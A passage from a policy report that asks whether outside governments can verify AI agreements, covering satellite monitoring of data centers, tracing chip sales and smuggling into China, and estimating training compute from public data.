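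On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows large parts of the foundations still missing. The builder could hardly have finished the foundations and then all the steel in eighteen days, and images from 28 May and 10 June show foundation work still going on. On 22 August, the eastern end of the main building still had exposed foundations with no steel frame above them. The Federation of American Scientists allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but most readers of the press release would have imagined a building much closer to completion.

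In the same April announcement, Khazna moved the end of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better. The company was right about the start of construction but wrong, or at least misleading, about the steel. A foreign government that had relied only on Khazna's announcements would have expected a working data center more than a year too early.

Almost any government can do this kind of check. Recent sharp images can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each, and interpreting them takes training, but people can learn the basics quickly. In February 2026 two American campaign groups offered a public webinar on the subject, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking*.

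In late 2024 the AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number, type and power consumption of chips are difficult to determine from above. The Federation replies in its report that images cannot show the chips but can confirm construction and visible equipment, and can support broad estimates of capacity. The report's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so was not a neutral judge of the method.

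Heim and Pilz still seem right about the type of chip, as the comparison between Horinger and Zhangbei shows, and getting the type wrong also makes the chip count wrong. The evidence since 2024 favours the Federation on a site's power capacity, but actual consumption is harder to estimate. Epoch AI says that data centers typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, and satellite images don't show how fast the fans are spinning. Thermal images might help. SatVu, which sells them, launched a satellite in March 2026 that can record heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, but the Federation leaves its use at data centers to future research.

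### How much compute is missing from the map?

Epoch AI's database covered 13 sites, all in the United States, when it launched in November 2025. Those sites had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15 per cent of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. By 16 September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent.

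At the central estimate, the researchers have missed slightly more compute than they have found. Within the interval, the missing compute could be anywhere from about a quarter of what they have found (at 79 per cent coverage) to more than twice as much (at 30 per cent).

The interval is wide partly because the world total and the compute at each site are both uncertain. Epoch AI calculated the total from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The two numbers are also related, because Epoch AI uses its data on chip ownership to decide which chips a site probably has. If it overestimated the supply of a new and powerful chip, both the world total and the estimates for individual sites could be too high, and the coverage might hardly change.

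Coverage measures compute rather than buildings, so it does not show how many sites are missing. The latest version of the database has 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. If the missing compute uses about as much electricity per unit as the known compute, it would draw another 18 GW. This could be about 180 sites of 100 MW or 1,800 sites of 10 MW. The actual mix of sizes is unknown, but there are almost certainly many more missing sites than known ones, because the researchers look for the largest first.

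Sites may be missing from Epoch AI's list for reasons other than secrecy. With some exceptions, Epoch AI leaves out data centers that began operating before 2024, and it has had only about a year to look for the others. The rapid rise in coverage from 15 to 44 per cent suggests that many of the missing sites were quite easy to find once somebody tried. Since September, coverage has risen by just two percentage points, even though the list has grown from 86 sites to 99. The added sites were probably smaller, and the world's stock of chips was growing at the same time. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so researchers have to keep adding large sites to prevent coverage from falling.

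### Why the United States is easier to see

Coverage has an obvious gap in China. Only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's data were Chinese in September 2026, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart of that data. Texas alone has 15 in the latest version. Globaia attributes the low Chinese number to the limits of open sources and warns against treating it as a measure of where companies are building.

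Some of the difference is real, however. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attributed 1.12 million to China. With so few chips, China would have far fewer large sites than the United States even if researchers could see both countries equally well. The available data do not show how much of the gap comes from China having fewer chips and how much from poor visibility.

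Paperwork is the main reason for the difference in visibility. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air quality permit for its backup power. The application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. It may also include blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. Local governments often put these documents online, so researchers can learn about a building before work on the site begins, whereas a satellite can show it only afterward.

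Permits also have weaknesses. Companies change their plans, as Microsoft did when it paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. Backup generator capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak power, but at the largest AI data centers it is increasingly much lower than the peak. Some American authorities publish very little. Still, outsiders can compare permits with images. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed more gas turbines than xAI had permission to run.

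Epoch AI has less evidence for sites in China. At Omaha, the researchers used regulatory filings, satellite images, the cooling model and data on chips. At Horinger, they had no such filings but could use Huawei's disclosures and a local government announcement. For a site at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) bases the timeline of 221 MW and 123,000 H100-equivalents on images, the cooling model and assumptions about chips. At Zhangbei, the researchers do not know what kind of cooling Alibaba uses.

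This probably makes the Chinese estimates less accurate as well as less numerous. Researchers test their model at sites where they have another source, and those are mostly places with good public records. The factor of 1.4 may therefore be too optimistic for Ulanqab or Zhangbei. An error like the one in Wisconsin could also last longer in China, where researchers have fewer documents to correct it.

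Epoch AI has sometimes chosen to publish less about China than it knows. In its older database of GPU clusters, it anonymizes the Chinese clusters and rounds their numbers to one significant figure. Its newer database names the Chinese sites and gives their locations.

Because of this gap, an excluded state could check American conduct much more thoroughly than Chinese conduct. The United States might reasonably object that an agreement relying on open sources would hold the more open country to a stricter standard, and it could most easily remove the imbalance by publishing less. It would be better for both members to publish the same few facts about every large site, such as its location, planned power and number of backup generators. Outsiders could then compare these declarations with satellite images in both countries.

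### Small sites and unknown users

Small data centers are hard to find anywhere. They may occupy part of an existing building in a city or an industrial estate, without rows of cooling units or their own substation. They also get less news coverage, which is where most discoveries begin. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers only above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

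That figure seems optimistic for outsiders with a modest budget. The Federation of American Scientists mostly limits its advice to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant share of the world's compute. The numbers apply to somewhat different tasks. An analyst who already has the address of a 20 MW data center may well recognise it in a sharp image, but finding it among thousands of similar buildings is much harder.

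How much the missed sites matter depends on what an agreement limits. If it restricts only the largest sites, outsiders can ignore the small ones. A limit on a country's total compute would be much harder to check, because every missed site would make the estimated total too low. Ten missed sites of 50 MW each would have as much power as one 500 MW site, which would be too large to miss.

Even a complete map would not show who uses each site. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from cloud companies, and the arrangement for a particular data center is often secret. Epoch AI knows that Google owns the chips at Omaha but labels as speculative its suggestion that Google DeepMind uses them. At Ulanqab, both the owner and the user are uncertain. VNET runs the site and has said that the site handles work related to training AI models, but ByteDance's involvement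 is only a guess.

A data center's location doesn't reliably show who controls its chips. The database includes two large data centers in Malaysia, for example, and a foreign company could rent the chips in such a place without any visible change to the building. If an agreement limited the activities of American and Chinese companies, rather than activities inside the two countries, an outside observer would have to find out who controls the chips.

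## Can outsiders follow AI chips from factory to user?

Companies that sell AI chips know who bought them, and they publish some of this information for their investors. Outsiders can therefore work forward from the factory, as well as start with a building and estimate what is inside.

Few companies make AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, and only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. Designers such as Nvidia sell the finished chips, often to companies such as Dell and Supermicro that build them into servers. Cloud companies buy many of the servers and rent them to AI developers.

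Public records are best near the start of the chain from factory to user. Listed companies report revenue every quarter, and analysts estimate prices and market shares. Further along, researchers have to look for customs records, Chinese tenders, online advertisements for banned chips, and court files.

### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts with the revenue from AI computing products in the company's accounts. It splits this among types of chip, mostly using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides by an estimated price:

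Chips sold = revenue from that type of chip / average price

Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue through October 2025 to the Hopper generation, which consists mainly of the H100 and the slightly newer H200. That equals 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or just over 5 million at $25,000. If the true average price was $25,000, an analyst who assumed $30,000 would overestimate the price by 20 per cent and undercount the chips by 17 per cent. This mistake is easy to make because large customers get discounts and Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. Published price estimates for the H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000.

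Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. These figures provide a check on Epoch AI's model, which estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The model's shortfall in Blackwells matters more than its excess in Hoppers, because each Blackwell has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100. If Huang's round numbers are exact, the shortfall of 460,000 chips amounts to about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, well above Epoch AI's central estimate of all the compute that smugglers have taken into China.

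Google designs its own chips and doesn't reveal how many it has, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and an estimate of what each chip costs to make. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips. Cambricon, a Chinese company listed in Shanghai, discloses more than Nvidia and reported selling 117,436 units in 2025. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,200 small chips for other devices and concluded that the remaining 110,000 were Cambricon's main data center chip.

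Epoch AI also checks its count of AI chips against the supply of components, which it estimates partly from TSMC's revenue and the memory makers' disclosures. If the chips it counted required more memory than the world produced, the count would be wrong.

### From chips to owners

Nvidia says its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue, but it doesn't give each one's share. Epoch AI divides that amount among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. Meta's capital spending grew so fast in 2025 that, if its share of Nvidia's sales had stayed constant, the portion of that spending going to Nvidia would have fallen. This seemed unlikely during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share from about 11 to 13 per cent.

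They also adjust for discounts. If the big buyers account for a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, they receive

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

times as many chips per dollar as the average price implies. With half the market and a 10 per cent discount, they would get about 5.6 per cent more.

For CoreWeave, a large cloud company, Epoch AI could use a stock market filing that listed 250,000 chips and 360 MW of power at the end of 2024. For xAI, it relies mainly on its own measurements of the Colossus data centers, so the xAI part of the ownership count can't be used to check the satellite work.

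Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. They call these units chips, but the numbers appear to be H100-equivalents, since other accounts of Epoch AI's world total use that unit. About 78 per cent of the compute therefore had a named owner, while Epoch AI had tied only about 15 per cent to an identified site.

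The "other" category is what remains after Epoch AI subtracts the chips of owners it can name, so the researchers' mistakes also affect it. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April error in which the researchers had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, which inflated both "other" and the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent.

Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. The owners are not always the users, so in September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of how much compute five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

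### How much AI compute does China have?

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives the most complete public estimate of China's compute in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The estimate adds up four sources of compute, measured in H100-equivalents.

| Source of compute | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
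| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies rent | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Epoch AI counts only chips inside China. Its figures imply roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and ChinaTalk's estimate without rented chips is 1.8 million. Most of the apparent disagreement is therefore about whether to count rented chips. But the two estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk took its figures for legal purchases and Huawei's output largely from Epoch AI.

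A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, provided a better test by estimating how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The two writers compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten.

A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to an official figure from a Chinese government speech, which put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second. The total equals about 800,000 H100-equivalents if the speaker meant 8-bit operations, or 1.6 million if he meant 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs half as fast. The higher figure would fit the outside estimates fairly well.

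Rented compute is the hardest part to estimate. Renting is generally legal, so there are few court cases to learn from. ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. King (2026) calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could increase China's AI compute by more than 60 per cent.

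#### Huawei's output

Analysts also disagree about how many chips Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, makes. Most estimate that it made 400,000 to 450,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, but the Financial Times reported 200,000. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* uses the lower figure, while Epoch AI's later sales data use about 400,000.

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ partly over which chips it made. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the 910B and 653,000 of the more powerful 910C, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. Epoch AI counts a 910B as about 0.35 H100-equivalents and a 910C as about 0.77, which puts SemiAnalysis's projection at about 550,000 H100-equivalents and Bernstein's at about 390,000. The US Commerce Department's figure was only 200,000 chips, or at most about 150,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI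 suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely in China, leaving out those Huawei made with parts from TSMC. It is also uncertain whether Huawei's chips perform as well in practice as their specifications suggest.

### Tracing smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But Chinese law does not prohibit selling these chips inside China, so dealers can advertise them and journalists can ask for a quote. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The quantities on offer implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, according to CNAS (2025). The institute called these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several dealers may have advertised the same servers.

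Reporters have got further by talking to the dealers. In 2024, journalists at The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million, according to Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In July 2025, the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and trade sources to report that smugglers had moved at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months, according to Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025).

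Chinese paperwork can reveal the intended buyers. Bloomberg examined investment approvals, tenders and company filings for data centers in China's western deserts, and found plans for more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips at about 30 sites. Most of the capacity was planned for one compound in Xinjiang, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Bloomberg's reporters also confirmed a construction site near Yiwu. This was good evidence that companies wanted the chips, but American officials doubted they could get so many. Retellings can easily confuse wanting the chips with obtaining them, as in the headline of Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*.

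Financing documents can link chips to a specific user. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Bloomberg used them to trace banned servers in China to the AI developer Moonshot. According to the filings, Moonshot rented the servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

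Trade records have so far exposed only a small part of the traffic. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The researchers had only six months of government records and counted only shipments whose documents explicitly mentioned the chips, so they would have missed any that smugglers labelled as something else, such as tea or toys.

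#### From known cases to a total

To estimate total chip smuggling, researchers have to add the cases that nobody noticed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts about 282,000 H100-equivalents in allegations on record through 2025. Some allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Assuming half did, about 140,000 were smuggled in the recorded cases. The true total would then be 175,000 if outsiders and police had detected 80 per cent of all smuggling, 560,000 if they had detected 25 per cent, and 1.4 million if they had detected 10 per cent. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

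Epoch AI made a second estimate from the Chinese side of the trade by multiplying the number of dealers by how much each sells. This method gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first. Epoch AI then combined the two estimates.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
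| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The three estimates confirm one another less than they appear to. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS model for its count of dealers. Epoch AI's two methods also share some evidence, because several smugglers appear in both. Combining the two methods gives a narrower interval than either gives alone, which is justified only if their errors are largely unrelated.

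A single disputed case also has a large effect on estimates of smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in an audit in late 2025. The missing 50,000 make up about 40 per cent of the alleged compute in Epoch AI's table. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them at other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's model allowed for the possibility that none had gone to China. However, Grunewald cites a report in The Information that one Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That report relied on two people who knew her, and some of those chips may be the same chips that Megaspeed imported. Grunewald also co-wrote the CNAS estimate, so the two sources are not independent.

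### What the Supermicro case took to uncover

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro: its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in Taiwan and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least $510 million of servers allegedly went there within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

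To deceive inspectors, the conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move serial number stickers onto them. Sun pleaded guilty in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant.

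Journalists had reported the smugglers' method, the brand of server and the rough size of the trade before the indictment. Allen's testimony cites a December 2024 report in The Information that smugglers were copying the serial numbers of Supermicro servers they had already sent to China, in order to pass inspections. The Financial Times had named Supermicro's products as popular on the Chinese black market.

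The prosecutors added the names, the dates, the dollar amounts and the role of one very large buyer. Their evidence included encrypted messages, false company records and footage from surveillance cameras in the warehouse. An outsider could get such material only from someone involved, while investigators can use subpoenas and search warrants. Access to the warehouse was not enough by itself, since a Commerce Department officer inspected the supposed servers in December 2025 and Sun lied to him about them. (A chip that reported its own location might be harder to fake than a sticker.)

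Public information became more useful once the size of the orders was known. Grunewald, citing press reports, identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm. He points out that $2.5 billion of servers would need more than 100 MW of data center capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents because of this one indictment.

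Outsiders learned these facts because American prosecutors chose to bring charges, which they may not always do. In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported insiders' claims that political appointees had obstructed other investigations. A month earlier, 15 security and AI policy specialists had asked the Justice Department to find out what Nvidia knew about smuggling by its customers, which they could not determine from public records (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026). The US government has a strong motive to expose chips going to China, but it would have much less reason to expose an American company that had broken an AI agreement.

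### What a government could learn without spies

A small ministry could estimate American companies' total compute fairly well from published accounts. It could also buy analysts' full reports. Epoch AI sees only parts of this research and warns in its *FAQ* that its own work is no substitute for the full reports. For China, the ministry could verify compliance only with a generous limit. If an agreement capped Chinese compute at 3 million H100-equivalents, ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million would not show whether China had complied. A cap of 6 million would have been safely above the range, but most of these figures describe the end of 2025 and are already a year old. The United States has since allowed H200 sales to China, and Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 have arrived.

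The ministry could name the owners of most of the world's AI compute, as long as those owners were large companies that report to shareholders. It would have trouble identifying owners that use shell companies and owners in China, where Epoch AI does not break down Nvidia's sales by buyer.

Sales figures rarely show where chips are, but they can show how many are still unaccounted for. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips in the first three quarters of 2025, and that about 250,000 were at Abilene by September. Roughly half must therefore have been at other sites, in transit or in storage. A government could ask Oracle where that half went, which is a more precise question than it could ask from a satellite image of Abilene alone.

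Some excluded states could also use their own records. Restricted chips have passed through Malaysia, Vietnam, India and Thailand, whose governments have customs declarations, company registers and applications for electricity connections that foreign researchers rarely see. These governments can also bring cases in their own courts, as Taiwan did in August 2026 when it indicted nine people over server exports to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). Customs officers in Bangkok or Penang could have compared the Supermicro orders with the local power supply long before prosecutors in New York did.

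## Can outsiders tell what is being trained inside?

A ministry that has measured a data center and traced its chips knows roughly how much computing the owner could do there. If an AI agreement limited the size of training runs, the ministry would also need to know how much computing the owner had actually done, and for what purpose. Researchers estimate the compute used in a training run either from the finished model or from the chips.

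### Two estimates of a training run

The first method needs the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and the number of tokens, the fragments of text from which the model learns:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations the chips do per parameter for each token. They do about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, then about four more operations to work out how the model should change.

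Many recent models use only a small part of themselves for each token, and only the active parameters count. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, applies the formula to LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses an average of about 48 billion at a time, and Meituan says it trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens:

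6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Using the headline figure of 1.6 trillion would give an answer 33 times too high. Even with the right figure, the formula leaves out some of the work, so Cunningham treats the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The second method is closer to what outsiders can observe:

Training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × duration in seconds

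Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful training calculations. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. If 100,000 H100-equivalents run at 35 per cent utilisation for 90 days, they perform

100,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is about the size of the largest training run known to Epoch AI, which used approximately 5 × 10²⁶ operations to produce xAI's Grok 4.

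Satellite images help with estimating the number of chips but provide little information about utilisation or duration. Suppose each of these three inputs is uncertain by a factor of 1.4, Epoch AI's usual margin for a site's power. The number of chips would then lie between 71,000 and 140,000, utilisation between 25 and 49 per cent, and duration between 64 and 126 days. Seismologists could reduce their uncertainty by averaging several estimates of the same explosion, but these inputs are different quantities that must be multiplied, so the uncertainty grows. If the errors are independent, it grows to a factor of 1.4^√3, or about 1.8, and the answer could be anywhere from 3.0 × 10²⁶ to 9.6 × 10²⁶. If all three errors were in the same direction, the answer could be as low as 2.0 × 10²⁶ or as high as 1.5 × 10²⁷.

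These assumptions may be generous. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips would take 49 days to complete a training run of about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, but gives a range of 33 to 146 days by varying only utilisation and the time lost to failures. Training in 16-bit rather than 8-bit format would also roughly halve the number of operations the chips could complete in a given time.

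With an uncertainty factor of 1.8, an outside estimate of 5.4 × 10²⁶ could not show that a developer had broken a limit of 5 × 10²⁶. The estimate would have to exceed about 9 × 10²⁶ before a foreign government could be fairly confident of a breach.

### What developers still publish

Outsiders can use the first formula only if the developer reveals the size of the model and of its training data, or if they can guess both. Developers have become less open about these figures. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run from Stanford University, scores AI companies on 100 indicators of openness about their main models. In its first edition, in 2023, no company was open about its training data or computing costs. In 2024, several disclosed for the first time the number of operations and the hardware used to train their flagship models. But in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025),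 the latest edition, the average score fell from 58 to 40, and training data and training compute were among the areas where companies disclosed least.

Part of the drop comes from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several old ones stricter, and scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. Still, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, a drop that the new criteria seem unlikely to fully explain. The average also hides wide differences between companies, which Stanford University (2025) describes as falling into three groups, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15. IBM scored highest, but it does not build the most capable models, so an excluded state would have little reason to worry about it.

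Epoch AI's database of more than 3,200 AI systems offers a less direct sign of the same trend. Epoch AI calculates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4, released in July 2025, still has the largest known training run. At that growth rate, somebody should have completed a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by July 2026. Either growth has slowed or outsiders can no longer tell how large the biggest runs are. The chips for a bigger run exist. At 35 per cent utilisation, the 1.475 million H100-equivalents at xAI's Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 run in less than six days.

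Developers that release their models for anyone to download can't easily hide the number of parameters, because users can count them. Most of the best such models are Chinese. Meituan also published the number of tokens and chips it used to train LongCat, but not how long the run took or what utilisation it achieved. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, disclosed the size of its Kimi K3 model but not how much data it was trained on, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens, the figure for LongCat. OpenAI published neither the size of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 nor the amount of training data. Outsiders can therefore often learn more about Chinese models than American ones, even though they can learn more about American buildings.

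### Why the building doesn't show its use

The same chips can train a model, run experiments or answer users' questions (known as *inference*). All three use electricity and produce heat, and the cooling fans look the same from above in each case. Final training runs take up a small share of a developer's compute, so an observer who assumed that a site had spent three months on a single run could be badly wrong. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that media reports indicate most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Cunningham thinks the final run may account for a fifth or less of a development programme's compute.

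Watching one site can also lead observers to underestimate a training run. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters because no single cluster had enough compute, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. Even a perfect measurement of one cluster would have captured only part of the run.

The boundary between training and inference has become less clear. *Pre-training* is the long first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. In *post-training*, the developer improves the model, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many possible answers, other software scores them, and the developer adjusts the model based on the scores. Cunningham points out that producing the answers takes most of the time. This work uses the chips in much the same way as serving customers does.

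Power use over time might reveal training. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so their demand for electricity can rise and fall within seconds. Requests from users arrive more irregularly. But a satellite photo captures only a moment, so an outsider would normally need a meter on the supply line to detect this pattern. An operator could also hide it by smoothing demand with batteries or giving idle chips meaningless work.

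Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that using power use to classify what chips are doing is "likely difficult" if a well-resourced state is trying to evade detection. They think it might be feasible if inspectors could briefly see the code, which would give them examples of power use known to come from training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a more modest use, in which inspectors would put sensors inside data centers and check whether the electricity used matched the owner's declared work. Even this poses unsolved technical problems, including how to predict the power use of a given piece of AI work. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images and other open sources as a less robust supplement. Power readings could eventually help inspectors whom the owner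 admits, but they offer little to outsiders for now.

### A smaller run can produce a better model

Even a perfect measurement of training compute would not show how capable the resulting model was. Before GPT-5, OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pre-training to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Instead, it probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year, yet it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding.

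Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to post-training. Developers used to spend about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. From about September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now match the result with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments and time, and it faced pressure from competitors.

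The comparison uses estimates and covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expected the reduction in compute to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total.

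Another example, mentioned by Epoch AI, is Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 but did not clearly outperform the best competing models. By contrast, some Western commentators place Kimi K3 among the most capable models, yet Cunningham estimates that its pre-training used only 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about a quarter of the 10²⁶ reporting threshold that the US government set in 2023. (The simple formula gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ for its 104 billion active parameters.) The estimate would be too low if Moonshot used much more data than Meituan.

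These cases weaken the argument for an agreement that limits only the size of training runs, because a member could stay within the limit and still produce much better models through new methods. Members would also have to decide which compute counts toward the limit. Epoch AI raises the case of a large model that generates training data for a smaller one, where it is unclear whether the large model's compute belongs in the smaller one's total. If the agreement didn't settle such questions, outsiders could measure everything correctly and still not know whether a member had complied.

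Compute is still informative. A state with very few chips can't run the experiments that the better methods depend on, and a hidden build-up of millions of chips would matter whatever their owner did with them. An excluded state could draw firmer conclusions about a country's total capacity than about any particular model.

### Which chips trained DeepSeek's model?

A disputed claim about the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how much outsiders can learn about a model's training. When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had also used Ascend chips for some of the training. If Huawei's chips could handle the most demanding work, American export controls would slow Chinese AI less than many people in Washington hoped.

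"Some of the training" could mean the enormous first stage or a small adjustment at the end, and Huawei did not say which in its own announcement. Then in July, a transcript leaked of a private meeting between investors and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. According to the transcript, Liang said DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips.

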